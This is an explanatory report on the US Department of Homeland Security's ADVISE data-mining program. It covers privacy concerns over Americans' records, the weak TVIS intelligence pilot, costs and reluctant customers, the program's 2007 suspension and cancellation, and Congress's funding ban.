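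The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "operational". An analyst can write an intelligence report without deciding to question or detain anyone, and none of the reviews identifies a person who was questioned or detained because of ADVISE. But an intelligence report can influence later decisions, so a false link in the graph could have affected those decisions even if the software's users didn't make them.

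### Were Americans' records involved?

ADVISE systems almost certainly held data on US persons. The Privacy Office's review shows that one source for the immigration demonstration, a law-enforcement database, covered citizens and permanent residents who had been investigated or arrested. It is uncertain whether the directorate loaded that database, but a department table from April 2006 provides further evidence. The table describes the no-fly list in TVIS as "almost certainly" containing data on US persons. It also lists a database of threat incidents and a set of "Patriot Reports" as loaded into TVIS, and marks both as containing such data.

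The July review names neither of those two sources. The Privacy Office wrote in a footnote that the intelligence office had supplied further data, which either held no personal information or went unused for technical reasons. That may be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the April table.

There is a similar gap for the weapons pilot. The Privacy Office ruled that the Privacy Act did not apply because intelligence agencies had removed information about US persons from the classified messages. But the April table lists two other sources for the pilot: foreign news reports and texts from a center that studies weapons proliferation. It describes both as likely to contain information on US persons, and the directorate had told the Privacy Office that it loaded data from both. If analysts searched these texts by an American's name, the Privacy Act could have applied.

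The amount of data on Americans is unknown. A senior department official told the Monitor anonymously, "We have no idea what information or how much was used."

### What the Privacy Office recommended

The Privacy Office concluded that testing new technology on real data without an assessment had created unnecessary risks. It recommended that the directorate test ADVISE on synthetic or non-personal data first, and use personal data only after showing that the tool was valuable and identifying suitable sources. The chief privacy officer would have to approve all the required documents before anyone loaded personal data. Those documents would have to address whether a successful test could lead to an operational decision.

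Other recommendations applied to the directorate's research in general. The two offices were to check all current projects that used personal information and build a shared collection of synthetic test data. The directorate appointed a full-time privacy officer, and the inspector general closed its own recommendation for a privacy liaison.

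## Why was ADVISE cancelled in 2007?

The Department of Homeland Security suspended ADVISE in March 2007 because it had not completed the required privacy assessments. When it cancelled the program that September, it instead said that commercial products did similar work and cost less to maintain. Between those dates, the department's Office of Inspector General reported that the main pilot was short of data and users, and that no office had agreed to take ADVISE over.

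### From suspension to cancellation

The Science and Technology Directorate shut down the pilots in March without announcing it. The department later said that testing would resume once it had finished the privacy analyses and public notices, according to the Associated Press. By then the directorate had dismantled TVIS, the intelligence analysts' pilot, and removed its data.

Over the next six months, officials gave conflicting accounts of the program. In June, a spokesman said in Government Executive's *Lawmakers move to halt funds for data-mining plan* (2007) that four test programs using ADVISE were under way and that only TVIS used data on individuals. The first claim conflicts with the March shutdown, unless the spokesman was counting tests the department still planned. The second was wrong, because the weapons pilot had also used personal information.

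On July 11 the DHS Privacy Office wrote that all ADVISE work had stopped, but it still expected three deployments: the Johns Hopkins tests on made-up records, a future biodefense system, and a new version of TVIS. The new TVIS would run for six months after the directorate loaded the data. Only the directorate's staff would operate it, while the intelligence analysts watched demonstrations. The aim was to find out whether ADVISE worked better than the analysts' existing tools, a question still unanswered after the first TVIS had run for two years.

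The inspector general's audit became public in mid-August, and Washington Technology's *Data mining program near rock bottom* described ADVISE as "on the verge of cancellation". But on August 28 The Christian Science Monitor reported that Larry Orluskie, a spokesman for the directorate, considered the program back on track, though he did not know whether the privacy assessment was complete or whether work had resumed.

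Eight days later, on September 5, department spokesman Russ Knocke told the Associated Press that ADVISE "is not expected to be restarted". Knocke said the directorate had determined that new commercial products offered "similar functionality while costing significantly less to maintain".

Officials later gave two more explanations. One official told GAO that the department's priorities had changed and that more cost-effective solutions were becoming available. In December 2007 another spokeswoman, Amy Kudwa, said in Route Fifty's *Despite controversy, DHS continues use of data mining* that ADVISE had completed its research cycle. None of these explanations mentions privacy, and Kudwa's is the least convincing, because in July the directorate was still planning a new test and Johns Hopkins had not finished its evaluation.

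### Why analysts did not use TVIS

Federal budget rules required ADVISE to have a business case, a document that justifies a project by describing its users' needs, the data it requires and the alternatives. The program's managers told the inspector general that they had not known this. The directorate was new and had no set process for research projects, so they relied on their own experience and concentrated on the engineering. Under Secretary Jay Cohen replied that ADVISE was not an information technology system and did not need a business case. The inspector general answered that the rules did not exempt research projects.

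The missing document mattered because the managers had not dealt with those questions in another way, and TVIS ran into trouble over both its data and its users' needs. The directorate had planned to load 15 data sources by 2007, but by March of that year it had loaded only seven small data sets. The national laboratories that built TVIS had warned that a lack of data could endanger it, but the directorate assumed that the intelligence office could easily obtain large amounts of data and relied on the analysts to supply it.

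The analysts could look up a good deal of information through their individual accounts, but they had no direct connection to the underlying databases and no authority to negotiate data-sharing agreements with the offices that owned them. They put the data they had into TVIS and learned no more from it than from their existing tools, which included Analyst's Notebook, a commercial program that also draws links among people, organizations and events.

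Loading the data was also slow. Much of what the analysts needed was in documents and e-mails, but TVIS worked best with structured records from databases. Someone had to read each document, tag the relevant parts by hand and enter them into the system. The analysts said they had no time for this and needed technical staff to do it.

The inspector general traced this problem to how the directorate had decided what to build. It had met with some of the department's analysts, but their office was new, its mission was unclear and its staff changed often. The directorate therefore turned to analysts at the national laboratories, who worked on long-term problems and could spend time preparing data, whereas the department's own analysts mostly had to answer urgent questions. The directorate also judged TVIS by technical measures, such as how many facts it could process at once, rather than ease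 of use.

The directorate had hoped to put TVIS on more than 100 analysts' desktops by the summer of 2007. In over two years of operation, only one or two analysts had access to it at any given time.

### Cost and customers

The directorate paid for ADVISE during the pilots but expected the offices that adopted it to pay for its upkeep. According to early estimates in the inspector general's audit, an office would pay at least $1 million to buy and install the system and about $400,000 a year to run it. Program officials gave GAO a different figure, $100,000 a year for each analyst.

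One estimate of upkeep is for a whole installation and the other is for a single analyst, so the two would agree for an installation with four analysts. At GAO's rate, upkeep for the 100 desktops planned for TVIS would have cost $10 million a year, nearly a quarter of the program's five-year budget, although the cost per analyst might have fallen with so many users.

Some offices also worried about housing the hardware, which needed a lot of electricity and gave off a lot of heat. The inspector general listed three prospective customers that had declined ADVISE, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others:

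| Office | Main objections | How clear the refusal was |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection, Office of Strategic Trade | Too expensive to set up and maintain | Clear. Officials had seen a demonstration and attended training before they turned it down. |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | No answer about training costs; not enough power and cooling | Less clear. The audit lists a refusal, but also says that officials could not decide without cost figures. They remained interested in the display software. |
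| Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Privacy concerns; preference for commercial software | Disputed. A senior official told the auditors that the office probably would not pay for ADVISE, but Cohen said it had not decided. |

To support his claim about the intelligence office, Cohen supplied an e-mail with the names of the sender and recipient blacked out. The inspector general would not rely on it and kept the finding.

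About a year before the audit appeared, an official in the intelligence office asked how ADVISE compared with other products and what it would cost to run. Program staff presented a comparison on March 15, 2007, more than two years after TVIS began operating. The office's leaders found the presentation too technical and were not convinced that ADVISE was unique or right for them.

During that presentation, the leaders learned of a commercial product called Riverglass, which an intelligence center in Illinois was already using. Riverglass used federated search, so it could search data where they were stored, whereas ADVISE needed a copy in one central place. The intelligence office preferred federated search and asked the directorate to test Riverglass. One official said the office would choose commercial software even if ADVISE worked slightly better, because commercial software would be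 easier to maintain.

Riverglass, a commercial product, might have spared the office the work of loading data. But the office would still have needed permission to search other agencies' databases, so Riverglass would not have solved the access problem that had held back TVIS.

In early 2007 the directorate began work on a smaller, much cheaper version of ADVISE. Laboratory officials said it could offer comparable capabilities but could not handle very large data sets. This version would have answered some of the objections about cost, but it lacked the main advantage ADVISE was supposed to have over commercial tools. The program's managers told the auditors that ADVISE would end unless they found a customer to help pay for its upkeep by 2008.

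### Evidence in favor of ADVISE

Analysts at the weapons and biodefense pilots told the inspector general that ADVISE's analysis was highly beneficial. Unlike TVIS, these pilots had enough data, because they had staff with time to load it. This suggests that ADVISE could be useful when it had enough data, and that the software was not the only cause of TVIS's failure. But the directorate funded both programs, so their analysts' approval does not show that any office would have paid for ADVISE from its own budget. By July the directorate had no plans to continue using ADVISE for the weapons work, according to the DHS Privacy Office.

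Federal and state analysts also generally rated ADVISE well in usability tests in early 2007, after the Johns Hopkins center trained them and gave them tasks to perform with it. The center had already loaded made-up data, however, so the participants did not have to do the work that TVIS's analysts found hardest. Cohen cited the tests as evidence that ADVISE was usable. The inspector general replied that they measured the quality of the interface, not whether the intelligence office could use the whole system in its daily work.

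The developers were also trying to make ADVISE simpler. They had built a ready-made search that would alert analysts when suspected terrorists traveled to the United States, and a keyword search for information on biological weapons such as anthrax.

Cohen disputed many of the inspector general's other findings. He said the directorate had worked effectively with the intelligence analysts, had compared ADVISE with alternatives, and was not directly responsible for the intelligence office's access to data. The inspector general agreed that the analysts had received training and support on site, but said the directorate had failed to win over their leaders and had made the comparison two years too late.

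The inspector general accepted Cohen's point about data access but said that someone should have settled the matter before the pilot began. The department's own barriers to sharing information were therefore partly to blame. Analysts had to submit written requests for information from other parts of the department. In February 2007 Secretary Michael Chertoff ordered all parts of the department to make sharing easier, but the order came too late to help the first TVIS.

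Analysts also still needed such a system. They told the auditors that Analyst's Notebook could not connect large amounts of information across databases, and that they feared they would miss links that might reveal a threat.

### What Congress did

For fiscal 2007, Congress responded to ADVISE mainly by ordering audits, and the program still had funding. Government Executive's *Lawmakers seek probe of Homeland Security data-mining project* (2006) reported that appropriators also expressed general concern about the department's data mining.

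The House went further for fiscal 2008. The House Appropriations Committee's report *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2008*, dated June 8, 2007, provided no funding for ADVISE. The bill also barred the department from spending money on the program until it completed the privacy impact assessment that GAO had recommended. The committee set the research budget line that covered ADVISE $2.5 million below the department's request. The $2.5 million may have been the amount the department wanted for the program, though the committee did not say so.

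The final law was stricter. The House Appropriations Committee's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* barred the directorate from using that year's research money for ADVISE "or any follow-on or successor program", with no exception for a completed assessment. The ban was much narrower than the one on Total Information Awareness, which had covered every federal agency. Another part of the department could still have paid for a similar system from its own budget.

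President George W. Bush signed the law on December 26, 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service, almost four months after the department dropped ADVISE. The law therefore did not cause the cancellation, but the House's June bill may have contributed to it. That bill would have required the department to assess the privacy risks of ADVISE before spending any more on it, and the department had long argued that the tool itself needed no such assessment.

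### Privacy, cost or the lack of an owner?

Privacy is the best explanation for the suspension. The inspector general wrote that the failure to address privacy in time had halted the program. But privacy does not explain why the department never restarted it, because by July the Privacy Office was reviewing a draft privacy assessment for the new TVIS, and the Johns Hopkins tests did not need one.

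Another of the department's programs, Secure Flight, recovered from a similar mistake. Unlike ADVISE, it had an agency that wanted to use it, the Transportation Security Administration, which was developing it to screen airline passengers. Secure Flight had also used real records in testing, and Congress had barred the agency from putting it into operation. The agency then issued a privacy assessment and stopped using commercial data, and by September 2007 it was preparing for new tests, the Associated Press reported. The House bill that gave ADVISE nothing included $25 million for Secure Flight, $28 million less than the White House had requested.

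Cost clearly mattered to the customs officials who turned ADVISE down. Knocke's broader claim about commercial products is harder to judge, because he named none in the statement quoted by the Associated Press. The analysts' complaints about Analyst's Notebook show that at least one commercial product could not do everything ADVISE was meant to do, but others may have been good enough for the smaller tasks the department's offices had in mind.

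The lack of an owner is the strongest explanation for the cancellation. The directorate did not intend to pay for upkeep indefinitely, and its managers had said the program would end if nobody else paid. Completing the privacy assessments earlier would not have made ADVISE cheaper for the customs office or saved the intelligence analysts from tagging documents by hand.

Still, privacy problems made it harder to find an owner for ADVISE. The senior intelligence official who doubted that the office would buy it mentioned both the commercial alternatives and concerns about privacy and data mining. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the cost of complying with privacy rules had reduced interest within the department. The privacy failure probably determined when ADVISE stopped, but the department might well have restarted it if one of its offices had been willing to pay for it.

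### What followed

The department continued other data mining after it dropped ADVISE. The inspector general had counted 12 data-mining programs in August 2006, and according to GAO, nine of them were already fully operational.

The directorate also continued separate research on visual analytics, which turns large amounts of data into pictures so analysts can spot patterns. The head of this research advised a center at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that had developed ADVISE. A department newsletter described how a day's video, phone calls, bank records, chat-room messages and intercepted e-mails might appear as a "blue-gray cloud", and how a growing ridge in a moving image might reveal a threat.

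Kudwa told Route Fifty that the research used only synthetic data and therefore involved no data mining. The department had made a similar argument about the empty ADVISE toolset. The research had a similar purpose to ADVISE, but it began in 2004, while ADVISE was still in development, so it is hard to call the research a "follow-on or successor program" of the kind Congress had banned.
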